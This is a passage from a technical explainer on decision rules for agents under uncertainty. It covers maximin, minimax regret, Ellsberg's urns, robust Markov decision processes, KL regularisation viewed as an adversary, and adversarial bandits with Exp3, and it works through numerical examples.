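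Randomising helps here only if the chances the mechanism sets can't depend on which arm the agent has drawn, though they may depend on *x*. If they can depend on each draw, the mechanism can always make the other arm the better one, and the expected regret of the mixed policy rises to 0.375. The agent would then do better to pull arm 2 every time.

The other two rules mostly make the same choice as maximin. Expected value does so under a uniform prior, though not under every prior. Hurwicz's rule scores arm 1 at 0.3 + 0.4*α* and arm 2 at 0.4 + 0.4*α*, so it picks arm 2 whatever the weight. The example is therefore a poor test of maximin against its rivals. Aryal and colleagues count it as a success that their agent has lower worst-case regret than a Bayesian agent with a badly chosen prior (0.3 a round against 0.5). But the mixed policy does better than both by that measure.

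The rules give different answers if arm 1's range is 0.3 to 0.9 and arm 2's is 0.4 to 0.45. The same calculation is now 0.5(1 − *x*) = 0.15*x*, which gives *x* ≈ 0.77.

| Policy | Guarantee | Largest expected regret | Average reward under a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always arm 2 (maximin) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.425 |
| Arm 1 with probability 0.77 (minimax regret) | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| Always arm 1 (expected value, uniform prior) | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

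Hurwicz's rule picks arm 1 if *α* is above about 0.18 and arm 2 if it is below. To avoid the risk of earning 0.1 less than it could have guaranteed, the maximin agent gives up 0.175 a round on average under the uniform prior and as much as 0.5 in the most favourable case. Its worst-case regret is now more than three times that of the Bayesian agent that always pulls arm 1, whereas the same comparison favoured maximin in the original bandit.

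### Choosing with no probabilities at all

Hurwicz also asked which rules remain open to someone who has no grounds for any probabilities. He found an answer in 1951 and later published a joint version with Arrow in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*. The 2020 essay on Hurwicz's criterion gives a simplified proof from four conditions. Preferences must be transitive. An option whose payoff is at least as high as another's in every possible world must be at least as good. It must not matter which world gets which payoff. Merging two worlds must also make no difference if each option has the same payoff in both.

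Each condition looks harmless, but together they imply that only an option's best and worst payoffs matter. For example, suppose that across three possible worlds, option A pays 0, 0 and 1, while option B pays 1, 1 and 0. Each option pays the same in the first world as in the second, so those two worlds can be merged. A then pays 0 and 1, and B pays 1 and 0. They differ only in which world has which payoff, so they are equally good. For the same reason, B is as good as option C, which pays 0, 1 and 1. A is therefore as good as C, even though A pays 1 in only one world and C does so in two. An option that pays 0, 0.5 and 1 is at least as good as A and no better than C, so it is equally good too.

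This is hard to accept, because C's reward is never lower than A's and is higher in one world. But preferring C contradicts the other conditions. An agent that follows such a rule also has no reason to prevent a harm that affects neither its best case nor its worst. A commenter on the essay draws the natural conclusion that without probabilities there is no principled way to weight the cases between the best and the worst, so no adequate rule is left.

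The theorem does not apply to minimax regret because minimax regret does not give a fixed ranking of options. If the agent compares two options at a time, it is indifferent between A and B (each can fall short of the other by 1) and between B and C, but it prefers C to A.

### Ellsberg's urns

Designers are seldom completely ignorant. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) examines cases between complete ignorance and a full prior. It describes two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. One holds exactly 50 of each colour, and the other holds them in an unknown ratio. A person wins $100 by correctly betting on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns.

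Most people do not care which colour they bet on in either urn. But whether the bet is on red or black, they would rather draw from the known urn than the unknown one. No probabilities fit these choices, because they imply that red and black each have a chance below one half in the unknown urn, and the two chances must add up to 1. A small minority prefer the unknown urn for both colours, which implies that the two chances add up to more than 1.

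Ellsberg gathered these answers by informally asking people, though he reports that an almost identical experiment by the economist John Chipman strongly supports them. He cared about choices that people stand by after reflection. Savage was among those who kept preferences that violate his own postulates.

A second case, with one urn, shows which postulate people violate. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown ratio. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets differs from the first only in that yellow wins under both instead of losing under both. This reversal violates Savage's *sure-thing principle*, which is that a choice between two actions should not depend on what they pay in cases where both pay the same. The principle does not account for the link between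 black and yellow. Fewer black balls means more yellow ones, so "black or yellow" wins with a chance of exactly two thirds.

Taking the worst *expected* payoff of each bet over the possible contents of the urn explains these choices. A bet on the known urn is worth $50. If the share of red in the unknown urn might be anything from 40% to 60%, a bet on either colour there is worth only $40. Taking the worst payoff itself does not explain the choices, because every bet might pay $0. Applying Hurwicz's rule to payoffs also fails, because every bet might also pay $100. The interval bandit needs expected payoffs too. Any single pull of either arm may pay 0, so the agent has to compare the arms by their lowest chances of paying (0.3 and 0.4).

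### Axioms for maximin over a set of priors

A set of probability distributions that takes the place of a single prior is called a *credal set* if it is closed and convex, which means that it includes its own boundary and every mixture of its members. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin expected utility with a non-unique prior*, worked out when a person's choices amount to maximin over such a set. Their theorem concerns *acts*, which assign to each state of the world a lottery with known chances. A *constant act* gives the same lottery in every state. To mix two acts, one mixes their lotteries state by state. The axioms are:

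- *Weak order*: the person can rank any two acts, and the ranking is transitive.
- *Certainty-independence*: the person prefers *f* to *g* exactly when they prefer *αf* + (1 − *α*)*h* to *αg* + (1 − *α*)*h*, for every constant act *h* and every *α* strictly between 0 and 1.
- *Continuity*: if *f* is better than *g* and *g* is better than *h*, some mixture of *f* and *h* is better than *g* and some other mixture of them is worse.
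- *Monotonicity*: if *f* gives a lottery at least as good as *g*'s in every state, *f* is at least as good as *g*.
- *Uncertainty aversion*: if *f* and *g* are equally good, any mixture of them is at least as good as either.
- *Non-degeneracy*: the person is not indifferent between all acts.

The first five axioms hold if and only if there are a utility function *u* and a credal set *C* such that the person ranks each act *f* by

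min over *P* in *C* of E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)].

The sixth makes *C* unique.

Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken the *independence* axiom of expected utility, which imposes the same condition as certainty-independence but for every act *h*, constant or not. They object that full independence ignores hedging. Suppose someone is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black from the unknown urn, and a fair coin tossed after the draw decides which bet counts. Whatever colour was drawn, the person has a one-half chance of winning, so the mixture is as good as a bet on the known urn and better than either bet alone. Full independence would require indifference between the mixture and the original bets. The objection does not apply to certainty-independence, because a constant act gives the same lottery in every state and so mixing with it cannot hedge. If full independence held as well, *C* would contain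 a single distribution and the rule would be ordinary expected utility.

Hedging also explains why minimax regret randomises in the interval bandit and maximin does not. Both arms can be at their lowest at the same time, so mixing them doesn't improve the worst-case reward. But each arm causes regret only when the other is better, so mixing them reduces the largest possible regret.

Gilboa and Schmeidler interpret *C* in two ways. It can be a person's own imprecise belief, or it can be the set of distributions possible in a statistical problem. They quote Wald as calling minimax generally reasonable when no prior exists or the experimenter does not know it, and the axioms support his view under the second interpretation. The theorem does not determine which distributions an agent should put in *C*. A designer also need not accept uncertainty aversion, which rules out the preferences of the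 minority who choose the unknown urn. Hurwicz's rule, applied to expected payoffs, allows for them. If the unknown urn might hold any number of red balls, a bet on it scores $100 × *α*, which is more than the known urn's $50 whenever *α* is above one half.

### The objection from remote possibilities

The best-known attack on maximin is a reply to the philosopher John Rawls, who had argued that people who did not know their own place in society would choose its institutions by maximin. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975) describes a New Yorker who is offered a dull, badly paid job in the city and an excellent job in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane might crash. Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, and death is worse than a poor job, so it requires staying in New York, however unlikely the crash and however good the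 Chicago job. It would also rule out ever crossing a street, for the same reason.

Harsanyi argues that the basic mistake in maximin is to let behaviour depend entirely on an event, however unlikely it is. He adds that maximin gives reasonable advice only when it does about as well as expected utility, and that when the two differ widely, expected utility gives the sensible answer.

The example refutes maximin over payoffs, but not maximin over a credal set that reflects what people know about flying. Suppose death has utility 0, the New York job 0.999 and the Chicago job 1. If the chance of a crash is at most one in a million, going to Chicago guarantees an expected utility of at least 0.999999, so the agent goes. It stays only if the set allows a crash probability above one in a thousand. Gilboa and Schmeidler's continuity axiom requires this kind of behaviour. Because the agent prefers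 the Chicago job to the New York job, and the New York job to death, there must be some small known risk of death that it would accept for the Chicago job.

Harsanyi's broader claim is harder to settle. In the second bandit the rules do differ widely. If the chances are spread evenly over their ranges, always pulling arm 1 earns 0.175 more a round and he is right. If an opponent holds both arms at their lowest, arm 2 earns 0.1 more. Harsanyi could answer that a Bayesian who expected such an opponent would pull arm 2 as well, and that is true. But the Bayesian agent then needs a sound estimate of how likely the opponent is, and the case for maximin was that nobody has one. (The trap bandit, among the later tests, puts numbers on the cost of getting that estimate wrong.)

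### Three ways to be less cautious

A designer who accepts part of Harsanyi's objection can restrict the set of cases before applying a worst-case rule. *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (Harikumar, Katt et al., 2026) considers a doctor choosing a treatment when a variable such as the patient's cholesterol level may differ from its recorded value. The doctor states how far the level might realistically vary, and the method picks the treatment with the best worst case within that range. If the treatment that looks best at the recorded value does much worse at nearby values, the method may pick a different one.

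Restricting the set removes far-fetched cases, but the decision then depends on where the designer sets the limits. In the second bandit, raising the lower limit for arm 1 from 0.3 to 0.42 switches maximin from arm 2 to arm 1. The choice can therefore depend on whether a single mechanism falls just inside or just outside the limit. Harikumar and colleagues also warn that underestimating the range makes decisions look safer than they are.

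A more gradual approach is to assign probabilities to sets. Aryal and colleagues' agent can do this. If it has grounds for weighting its hypotheses, it takes the worst case within each one and averages the results. Otherwise, it pools the hypotheses and takes the worst case over all of them.

Suppose the agent in the second bandit has two hypotheses. On the first, the mechanism is ordinary and the arms pay with the chances at the middle of their ranges, 0.6 and 0.425. On the second, it is hostile and the chances may be anything in the ranges. If the hostile hypothesis has weight *w*, the arms are worth

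arm 1: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.3*w*

arm 2: 0.425(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w*.

The agent pulls arm 1 when *w* is below about 0.64. A hypothesis with a weight of one in a million hardly affects the choice, as Harsanyi asked. Ellsberg had proposed a rule of the same form for his urns, in which the weight on the best estimate expresses the person's confidence in it.

However, the resulting number is no longer a guarantee. With *w* = 0.1, arm 1 has a value of 0.57, but against a hostile mechanism it may still yield only 0.3. The weights are also a prior, which the designer can get wrong. A learning agent also has to revise them, and Bayes' rule alone is not enough for this when the hypotheses are sets.

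The remaining reply is to use regret in place of reward. This works in the second bandit, where minimax regret pulls arm 1 about 77% of the time, but a traveller who has no bound on the chance of a crash would still almost always stay. Going to Chicago risks a regret of 0.999 if the plane crashes, and staying risks 0.001 if it does not. An agent that randomises to minimise its largest expected regret would therefore go with probability 0.001. Using regret reduces caution when the possible gain is large compared with the possible loss, so it makes little difference when the worst case is a catastrophe.

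Minimax regret also depends on which options are available. Suppose the agent in the second bandit must pick one arm outright. The largest regret is 0.15 for arm 1 and 0.5 for arm 2, so the agent picks arm 1. Now suppose there is also a third arm, whose chance of paying might be anything from 0 to 1. Because it might pay every time, the largest regret rises to 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.6 for arm 2. The third arm's own largest regret is 0.9, so the agent switches to arm 2 because of an arm it does not pull. Anyone who can add options could exploit this.

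### Matching the rule to the aim

Maximin suits a designer who needs a guaranteed minimum expected outcome and can justify the limits of the uncertainty set. The clearest case is when the agent faces a real opponent, who has an incentive to bring about the worst case. Maximin is a poor choice when missing out on benefits would do serious harm. For example, a medical system does not keep patients safe if it withholds an effective treatment because the treatment's worst case is slightly worse than doing nothing.

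Minimax regret fits that situation better because it measures missed benefits and incurred losses on the same scale. For the same reason, it is a poor choice when only one of these is permanent, unless the designer accounts for the permanence in the utilities.

Expected value under a prior is the natural rule when the agent makes many recoverable choices and has trustworthy frequencies to base the prior on. Hurwicz's rule is the hardest to justify on safety grounds because a positive *α* can lead the agent to accept a lower minimum reward in pursuit of a best case that a hostile mechanism will always prevent.

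A designer can also set a minimum guarantee and maximize expected value among the policies that meet it. In the second bandit, suppose the agent must guarantee an average of at least 0.35. A policy that pulls arm 1 with probability *x* guarantees 0.4 − 0.1*x*, so *x* can be at most 0.5. Under the uniform prior, the best allowed policy pulls each arm half the time and earns about 0.51 a round, compared with 0.425 for maximin. If the prior is wrong, the agent may earn less than 0.51, but its expected reward is still at least 0.35 as long as the ranges are right.

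## Computing a policy that holds against the worst reward

In the two-armed case, the agent finds its best guarantee by comparing two numbers. Most agents face a series of decisions, where each action also changes the state they will be in next. An action with a high immediate reward may lead to a state where every later reward is low. To compute a guarantee, the agent must therefore also work out what an adversary could do at every later step.

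### Planning as a game

The standard model of such problems is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of states, actions, a reward *r*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *s*, and a probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that the next state will be *s*′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent maximises its expected total reward, with each reward multiplied by *γ* for every step of delay.

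The *value* of a state, *v*(*s*), is the most an agent can expect to earn from there. Ordinary planning relies on the Bellman equation, which defines each state's value through the values of the states that may follow it:

*v*(*s*) = max over *a* of [*r*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *v*(*s*′)].

A *robust* Markov decision process has an uncertainty set of rewards and transition probabilities in place of a single *r* and *P*. The agent picks a policy, and an adversary who knows the policy picks whichever member of the set makes it earn least. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces the idea back to 1973. The robust version of the Bellman equation comes from two papers of 2005, one by Iyengar and the other by Nilim and El Ghaoui. They worked with uncertain transitions, but *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023)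 covers uncertain rewards too. In that form the equation is

*v*(*s*) = max over *a* of min over (*r*, *P*) in *U*(*s*, *a*) of [*r*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *v*(*s*′)].

Here *U*(*s*, *a*) is the set of rewards and transition probabilities that the agent considers possible for action *a* in state *s*. The agent chooses the action that maximizes value, and the adversary then chooses the rewards and transition probabilities from this set that minimize it. Because *v*(*s*′) on the right is also a worst-case value, the agent plans for an adversary who chooses again at every later step.

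Suppose a machine earns a reward every day until it breaks, and nothing after that. Running it hard earns 1 a day, with a daily chance of breaking between 5% and 20%. Running it gently earns between 0.6 and 0.7 a day, with a daily chance of breaking between 2% and 5%. Let *γ* be 0.9. The adversary always picks the lowest reward and the highest chance of breaking. The value *v* of running the machine hard every day then satisfies *v* = 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × *v*, which gives 3.57. For running it gently, *v* = 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.95 × *v*, which gives 4.14, so the robust agent runs it gently. If the machine is as good as the ranges allow, running it gently earns 5.93, while running it hard would have earned 6.90.

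An agent can solve the equation by *value iteration*. It starts with a value of zero for every state, computes the right-hand side, uses the results as the new values, and repeats. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most *γ*. In the machine example, running the machine hard has the higher value for the first six sweeps, because a breakdown loses little reward over a few days, and running it gently has the higher value from the seventh sweep onwards.

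When only the rewards are uncertain and each has its own range, the computation is even easier. The adversary sets every reward to its lower limit, and the agent solves an ordinary Markov decision process with those rewards.

### What rectangularity buys and costs

The robust Bellman equation works only if the adversary can choose separately in each state. A set that allows this is called *rectangular*, because in a rectangle with sides along the axes, any x-coordinate can be paired with any y-coordinate. In an *sa-rectangular* set, the adversary also chooses separately for each action. In an *s-rectangular* set, the choices for different actions in the same state may depend on each other, but choices in different states must be independent.

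Rectangularity makes planning feasible because, once the agent has fixed a policy, the adversary also faces an ordinary Markov decision process, which value iteration can solve. This process has the same states as the agent's. The adversary's actions in each state are the rewards and transitions the set allows there, and its reward is the agent's with the sign reversed.

Without rectangularity, even finding the guarantee of one given policy can be *NP-hard*, which means that no known method is fast on all large cases. Grand-Clément proves this with what is, in effect, a problem about a tourist who moves between *n* towns along one-way roads and earns a reward of 1 for each day in the home town. The tourist makes no choices. The adversary sets the probability of taking each road, but the probabilities of the roads into each town must add up to 1, as must those of the roads out of it. The average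 gap between visits home is therefore at most *n* days. The tourist's discounted reward is lowest if every gap is exactly *n* days, and the adversary can arrange that only if the roads allow a round trip that visits every town once. A method for computing the tourist's worst case would therefore also determine whether such a trip exists, which is known to be NP-hard.

The rule about incoming roads makes the problem hard because it ties the adversary's choice in one town to its choices in the others. If the adversary could choose separately in each town, it could send the tourist round a small loop away from home. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) adds that for non-rectangular sets, where choices in different states are linked, no Bellman equation has errors that shrink with each sweep, so value iteration also fails.

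Designers therefore tend to assume rectangularity whether or not it is true, and this can make the agent too cautious. Take an example adapted from Grand-Clément, in which a single unknown number *p* between 0 and 1 affects two states. The agent starts in one or the other with equal chances and acts once. In state A its best action earns 1 − *p* on average. In state B it can decline and earn 0, or gamble and earn 2*p* − 1 on average. A high *p* is bad in A but good in B, so the agent can hedge. If it gambles half the time in B, its expected reward is

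½ · (1 − *p*) + ½ · ½ · (2*p* − 1) = 0.25,

whatever *p* is. Now suppose the designer makes the set rectangular, so that the adversary can use one *p* in A and another in B. It picks 1 in A, where the agent then earns nothing, and 0 in B, where gambling would lose 1. The agent never gambles, and its guarantee is 0. It has given up a guaranteed 0.25 out of fear of a world in which *p* has two values at once.

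Step-by-step planning in inverse reward design has the same flaw, since it penalized a single path for lava under one reward function and for swamp under another. The resulting guarantee is lower than it needs to be but still true, because the enlarged set contains every world in the original one.

Some uncertainty sets keep part of the links between states and still allow efficient planning. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes sets in which shared factors drive the transitions out of some states, while the adversary chooses transitions separately for each of the other states. A designer might use one if the weather affects all of a robot's outdoor states but none of its indoor ones. All these methods assume that the agent already has the right set, and learning it from experience is a separate problem.

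### Why robust policies randomise

The best policy against the worst reward may need to choose actions at random, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that doesn't. Suppose a predictor knows the agent's policy and puts a reward of 1 in whichever of two boxes the agent is less likely to open, leaving the other empty. An agent that always opens the same box earns 0. An agent that opens box 1 with probability *x* earns *x* on average when the reward is in box 1 and 1 − *x* when it is in box 2, so its guarantee is the smaller of the two. The guarantee is highest, at one half, when *x* is one half.

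As in the interval bandit, this works only if the predictor can't foresee how the coin will land.

Randomising also helps only because the contents of the boxes depend on each other. An adversary who empties one box has to fill the other. The set is s-rectangular but not sa-rectangular, and the equation must let the agent choose a probability *d*(*a*) for each action before the adversary replies:

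*v*(*s*) = max over *d* of min over (*r*, *P*) in *U*(*s*) of Σ *d*(*a*) · [*r*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *v*(*s*′)].

If the designer let each box's reward vary independently from 0 to 1, the adversary could empty both boxes, and flipping the coin would no longer help.

When rounds repeat, the agent may do better by remembering what happened. In Grand-Clément's version, the adversary decides once, at the start, which box will hold the reward in every round. The agent can flip a coin in the first round, see which box held the reward, and open that one in every later round. With *γ* = 0.9 and two steps per round, this guarantees 4.29, compared with 2.37 for flipping a coin every time and 4.74 for an agent that knew the right box from the start. The gain disappears if the adversary can also fill a box at random each round, with even odds. Memory then doesn't help the agent predict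 where the next reward is, and every policy earns one half per round on average.

Random policies can be hard to justify in practice. Grand-Clément gives the example of explaining to a doctor why a random number should decide a patient's treatment. This objection is strong when no one is trying to predict the choice. An illness doesn't respond to a treatment policy the way the predictor responds to the agent's odds, so a designer needs another reason to randomise treatments, such as a set of possible illnesses in which one treatment works exactly when another fails.

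### Penalties that act as an adversary

An agent with too many states to list can't solve the equation one state at a time, but it can play out the game numerically. Liu and colleagues alternate between several small steps by the adversary towards a worse reward function within the set and one small step by the agent towards a better policy. They prove that, for well-behaved objectives, this approaches a point at which no small change to the policy helps, though a very different policy might have a better guarantee. For other objectives, the updates may cycle instead of settling, so the method adds a penalty for moving far from a reference point. If the adversary's search misses the worst reward function, the computed guarantee is too high.

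Another approach needs no explicit adversary. Many learning algorithms use *regularisation*, adding a term to the objective that favours some policies over others. A common choice is to reward the policy's *entropy*, H(*π*) = −Σ *π*(*a*) log *π*(*a*), which measures how random the policy is. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, showed that rewarding entropy amounts to maximin over a particular set of reward functions.

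The proof for a single choice is short. For any probability distribution *q* over the actions, −Σ *π*(*a*) log *q*(*a*) is at least H(*π*), and the two are equal when *q* = *π*. The entropy is therefore the smallest value this sum can take, which gives

E*π*[*r*(*a*)] + H(*π*) = min over *q* of E*π*[*r*(*a*) − log *q*(*a*)].

The left side is what the regularised agent maximises. The right side is its worst-case expected reward when an adversary may replace *r*(*a*) with *r*(*a*) − log *q*(*a*) for any *q*. In ten simulated bandits with five arms each, Eysenbach and Levine's regularised learner reached the best possible worst-case expected reward over this set of rewards. A standard method for two-player games did so only when it was also given the rewards of arms it hadn't pulled.

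In that set, the adversary can only raise rewards, because *q*(*a*) is a probability and so −log *q*(*a*) is never negative. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) points out that plain entropy therefore protects only against rewards that are higher than stated. For two actions with stated rewards of 1 and 0, the "guarantee" is 1.31, which is more than either stated reward.

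They get a more useful result by penalising distance from a *reference policy* *π*₀. The measure of distance is the *KL divergence*, KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀) = Σ *π*(*a*) log(*π*(*a*)/*π*₀(*a*)), which is zero when the two policies are the same. Let *λ* be the weight of the penalty, and let *Δ*(*a*) be the amount by which the stated reward for *a* exceeds the true one. Then E*π*[*r*] − *λ* KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀) is exactly the policy's worst-case expected reward over all errors that satisfy

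Σ *π*₀(*a*) exp(*Δ*(*a*)/*λ*) ≤ 1.

To see why, write *q*(*a*) for *π*₀(*a*) exp(*Δ*(*a*)/*λ*). The condition says that these numbers add up to at most 1. The expected overstatement is

E*π*[*Δ*] = *λ* KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀) − *λ* E*π*[log(*π*(*a*)/*q*(*a*))].

The last expectation can't be negative when *q* adds up to at most 1, so the adversary can take away at most *λ* KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀). It reaches this maximum by setting *q* = *π*, which overstates each reward by *λ* log(*π*(*a*)/*π*₀(*a*)).

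### A case with two rewards

Suppose the stated reward is 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2. The reference policy picks each action half the time, and the penalty has weight 1. The best regularised policy picks each action with probability proportional to *π*₀(*a*) exp(*r*(*a*)), which gives e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.73 for action 1 and 0.27 for action 2.

The adversary's worst error for this policy overstates the reward of action 1 by log(0.73/0.5) ≈ 0.38 and understates that of action 2 by 0.62. The true rewards are then 1 − 0.38 = 0.62 and 0 + 0.62 = 0.62. The adversary has lowered the reward of the action the agent favours, as the predictor does with a favoured box. Both actions are worth the same, so the agent can't gain by changing its probabilities.

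| Policy | Expected stated reward | Guarantee over the allowed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Action 1 with probability 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Each action half the time | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the stated rewards are correct, the regularised agent gives up 0.27 to double its guarantee.

However, the set of allowed errors excludes some mistakes that the penalty might be expected to cover. Suppose action 1 is really worth 0.5 instead of the stated 1, and action 2 is worth 0, as stated. This error is outside the set because ½ · e^0.5 + ½ · e^0 is about 1.32, which exceeds the limit of 1. The policy then earns only 0.37, well below the 0.62 guaranteed for errors in the set. For the set to include an overstatement of 0.5 for action 1, action 2 must really be worth at least 1.05. The penalty therefore protects the agent against neglecting a good alternative, but not against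 a favoured action being worse than stated when the alternatives are no better than stated.

The penalty weight sets how large the errors may be. At weight 0.1, the agent almost always takes action 1, and the set allows overstatements of at most 0.07. At weight 2, the agent takes action 1 only 62% of the time, and the set allows overstatements of up to 1.39. In longer problems the condition applies in each state separately, so the adversary is again s-rectangular. Brekelmans and colleagues trained agents in a small grid where one square gave a reward of 5 and stepping in water gave a reward of −1. A heavy penalty let the agent withstand larger cuts to its rewards but lowered its regularised value, while an agent with a light penalty behaved almost as if there were no adversary.

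### Errors too large for the penalty

The condition on *Δ* also shows when a KL penalty will fail. It limits the average of exp(*Δ*/*λ*) under the reference policy, so it allows very large overstatements only for actions that policy takes extremely rarely. An error is *light-tailed* if large values become rare at least exponentially fast, and *heavy-tailed* if they don't. With heavy-tailed overstatements, the average is infinite for every penalty weight *λ*, so no KL penalty guards against them.

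A text-writing system's reference policy might produce a certain worthless output once in a million attempts. With a KL penalty of weight 1, producing it every time incurs a penalty of log(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8. If the proxy reward overstates the output's value by 7, the penalty outweighs the gain, and the best regularised policy raises its frequency only to about one in a thousand. If the proxy overstates it by 1,000, the best policy produces it almost every time. Even a small KL divergence doesn't prove that a policy is safe. With the overstatement of 1,000, producing the output 1% of the time gives a divergence of only 0.08, but adds about 10 to the average proxy reward while slightly lowering the quality of the work.

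*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general results of this kind for policies trained on a learned reward. If the errors are light-tailed, the best policies reach arbitrarily high true utility as the penalty is relaxed. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies reach arbitrarily high proxy reward with no more true utility than the reference policy. The paper also reports a search for extreme errors in existing reward models, with results consistent with light tails. This is reassuring about those models, but a search may miss the rarest and largest errors. The paper warns that heavy tails are common enough elsewhere to be a risk for future sources of reward.

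KL divergence has a related weakness when it limits the adversary's choice of *transitions*. Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), in *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, consider a step near a cliff with a nominal value of 57.5, where the agent's best estimate gives a fatal outcome zero probability. An adversary limited to a KL divergence of 0.25 must also give that outcome zero probability, because otherwise the divergence would be infinite, and the worst value it can produce is −3.4. Ganguly and Křetínský prefer the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how much probability the adversary moves and how far. An adversary limited to a Wasserstein distance of 0.25 can reach the fatal outcome, and the worst value is −345.

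### The Ambiguous Bridge

Ganguly and Křetínský use this distance to make an agent less cautious as it learns. The agent has a belief about which type of opponent it faces. Its uncertainty set contains all transition probabilities within a certain distance of the average under that belief, and this limit is proportional to the belief's entropy. The agent therefore plans for a strong adversary when it has no idea which type it faces, and almost as if there were no adversary when it is nearly sure.

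In one example, an agent crosses a bridge. Sprinting costs 1 and crawling costs 20. Reaching the far side is worth 100, and falling is worth −1,000. Crawling always gets the agent across, but sprinting works only in a benign world and leads to a fall in an adversarial one. The agent crawls until *b*, its belief that the world is benign, reaches about 0.983, and then switches to sprinting.

An agent that maximises expected value switches at the same point. Sprinting is worth −1 + 100*b* − 1,000(1 − *b*) = 1,100*b* − 1,001, and crawling is worth 80. The two are equal when 1,100*b* = 1,081, so *b* ≈ 0.983.

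| Belief in a benign world | Sprint, expected value | Crawl, expected value | Sprint, robust value | Crawl, robust value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −451 | 80 | −1,001 | −682 |
| 0.85 | −66 | 80 | −531 | −385 |
| 0.983 | 80 | 80 | −16 | −16 |
| 0.99 | 88 | 80 | 26 | 18 |

The robust term doesn't affect the switch because the adversary may move the same amount of probability from the far side to the fall whichever way the agent crosses. Each unit moved lowers the value by 1,100, so near the switch both values drop by the same amount. Ganguly and Křetínský acknowledge this and note that it depends on the symmetry of the example. The robust term lowered the agent's estimate of how well it would do but didn't change what it did, so the example is not evidence that the method makes an agent behave more safely.

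The lower values could make the agent behave worse if it had another option. Crawling succeeds in both worlds and earns 80 in each, yet at *b* = 0.5 the robust agent values it at −682. Suppose the agent could also stay where it is, for a guaranteed value of 0. It would then stay put for every belief between about 0.014 and 0.986, giving up the 80. Above that range it would sprint, and below it, when almost certain that the world was adversarial, it would crawl.

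The method would add useful caution if the uncertainty applied only to sprinting. The agent would then keep crawling until *b* reached about 0.998, when the chance of an adversarial world would be about 0.2%. The agent that maximises expected value starts sprinting when that chance is 1.7%.

An agent can confine the uncertainty like this by averaging the worst cases of the separate hypotheses, as Aryal and colleagues' agent can. Bernhard and Knoll (2020) do this for self-driving cars in *Robust Stochastic Bayesian Games for Behavior Space Coverage*. They divide everything another driver could physically do into ranges, such as ranges of the gap the driver would accept at a junction. The car assumes the worst behaviour within each range and weights the ranges by how well they fit the behaviour observed so far. Narrower ranges make it less cautious. In simulated junction crossings and lane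 changes, it succeeded more often than a planner that averaged without considering worst cases, and did as well as one that knew how the other drivers behaved. On the bridge, crawling works under both hypotheses, so this rule would value it at 80.

Linking caution to entropy also gives a confident agent little protection when it is wrong. If the agent believes with probability 0.999 that the world is benign, its uncertainty set allows the adversary to move less than 1% of the probability. The agent therefore sprints, even though it will fall if the world is adversarial.

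## Learning when an adversary may set every reward

When each reward may be anything from 0 to 1, every policy guarantees a reward of only 0, so maximin can't help the agent choose. The agent can still learn if its benchmark depends on the rewards that actually occur.

In the *adversarial bandit*, the rewards may be any sequence. In each round the adversary assigns a reward to every arm, and the learner pulls one arm and sees only that arm's reward. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of choosing routes for data packets through a network, where the reward for each route may follow no fixed distribution.

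No learner can reliably choose the best arm in every round. Suppose a fair coin decides, in each of 10,000 rounds, which of two arms gives a reward of 1 and which gives 0. The best sequence of pulls earns 10,000, but no learner can earn more than 5,000 on average. The usual benchmark is therefore the best *single* arm in hindsight, which is the arm with the highest total reward over the whole run. *Hindsight regret* is that arm's total minus the learner's total.

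### How Exp3 works

Auer and colleagues' algorithm, Exp3, keeps a weight *w*ᵢ for each of *K* arms, and all the weights start at 1. Every round has four steps:

1. Turn the weights into probabilities, *p*ᵢ = (1 − *γ*) · *w*ᵢ / Σ*w*ⱼ + *γ*/*K*. The number *γ* is the share of exploration, spread evenly over the arms.
2. Draw an arm with these probabilities and observe its reward *x*.
3. Estimate the reward of every arm in that round, as *x*/*p* for the arm pulled (where *p* was its probability) and 0 for the others.
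4. Multiply the weight of the arm pulled by exp(*γ* · *x*/(*pK*)).

The division in step 3 corrects for the learner pulling some arms less often than others. If the learner pulls an arm with probability *p*, the arm's estimate is *x*/*p* when it is pulled and 0 otherwise, so its average estimate is *p* · *x*/*p* = *x*, the true reward. Without the division, an arm would look better just because the learner pulled it more often.

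For 2 arms and 10,000 rounds, the recommended *γ* is about 0.009. A reward of 1 in the first round gives an estimate of 2 and raises that arm's weight by 0.9%. If an arm has the lowest probability that exploration allows, 0.45%, a reward of 1 gives an estimate of about 223 and multiplies its weight by 2.7. A rarely chosen arm that becomes good can therefore recover quickly once the learner tries it.

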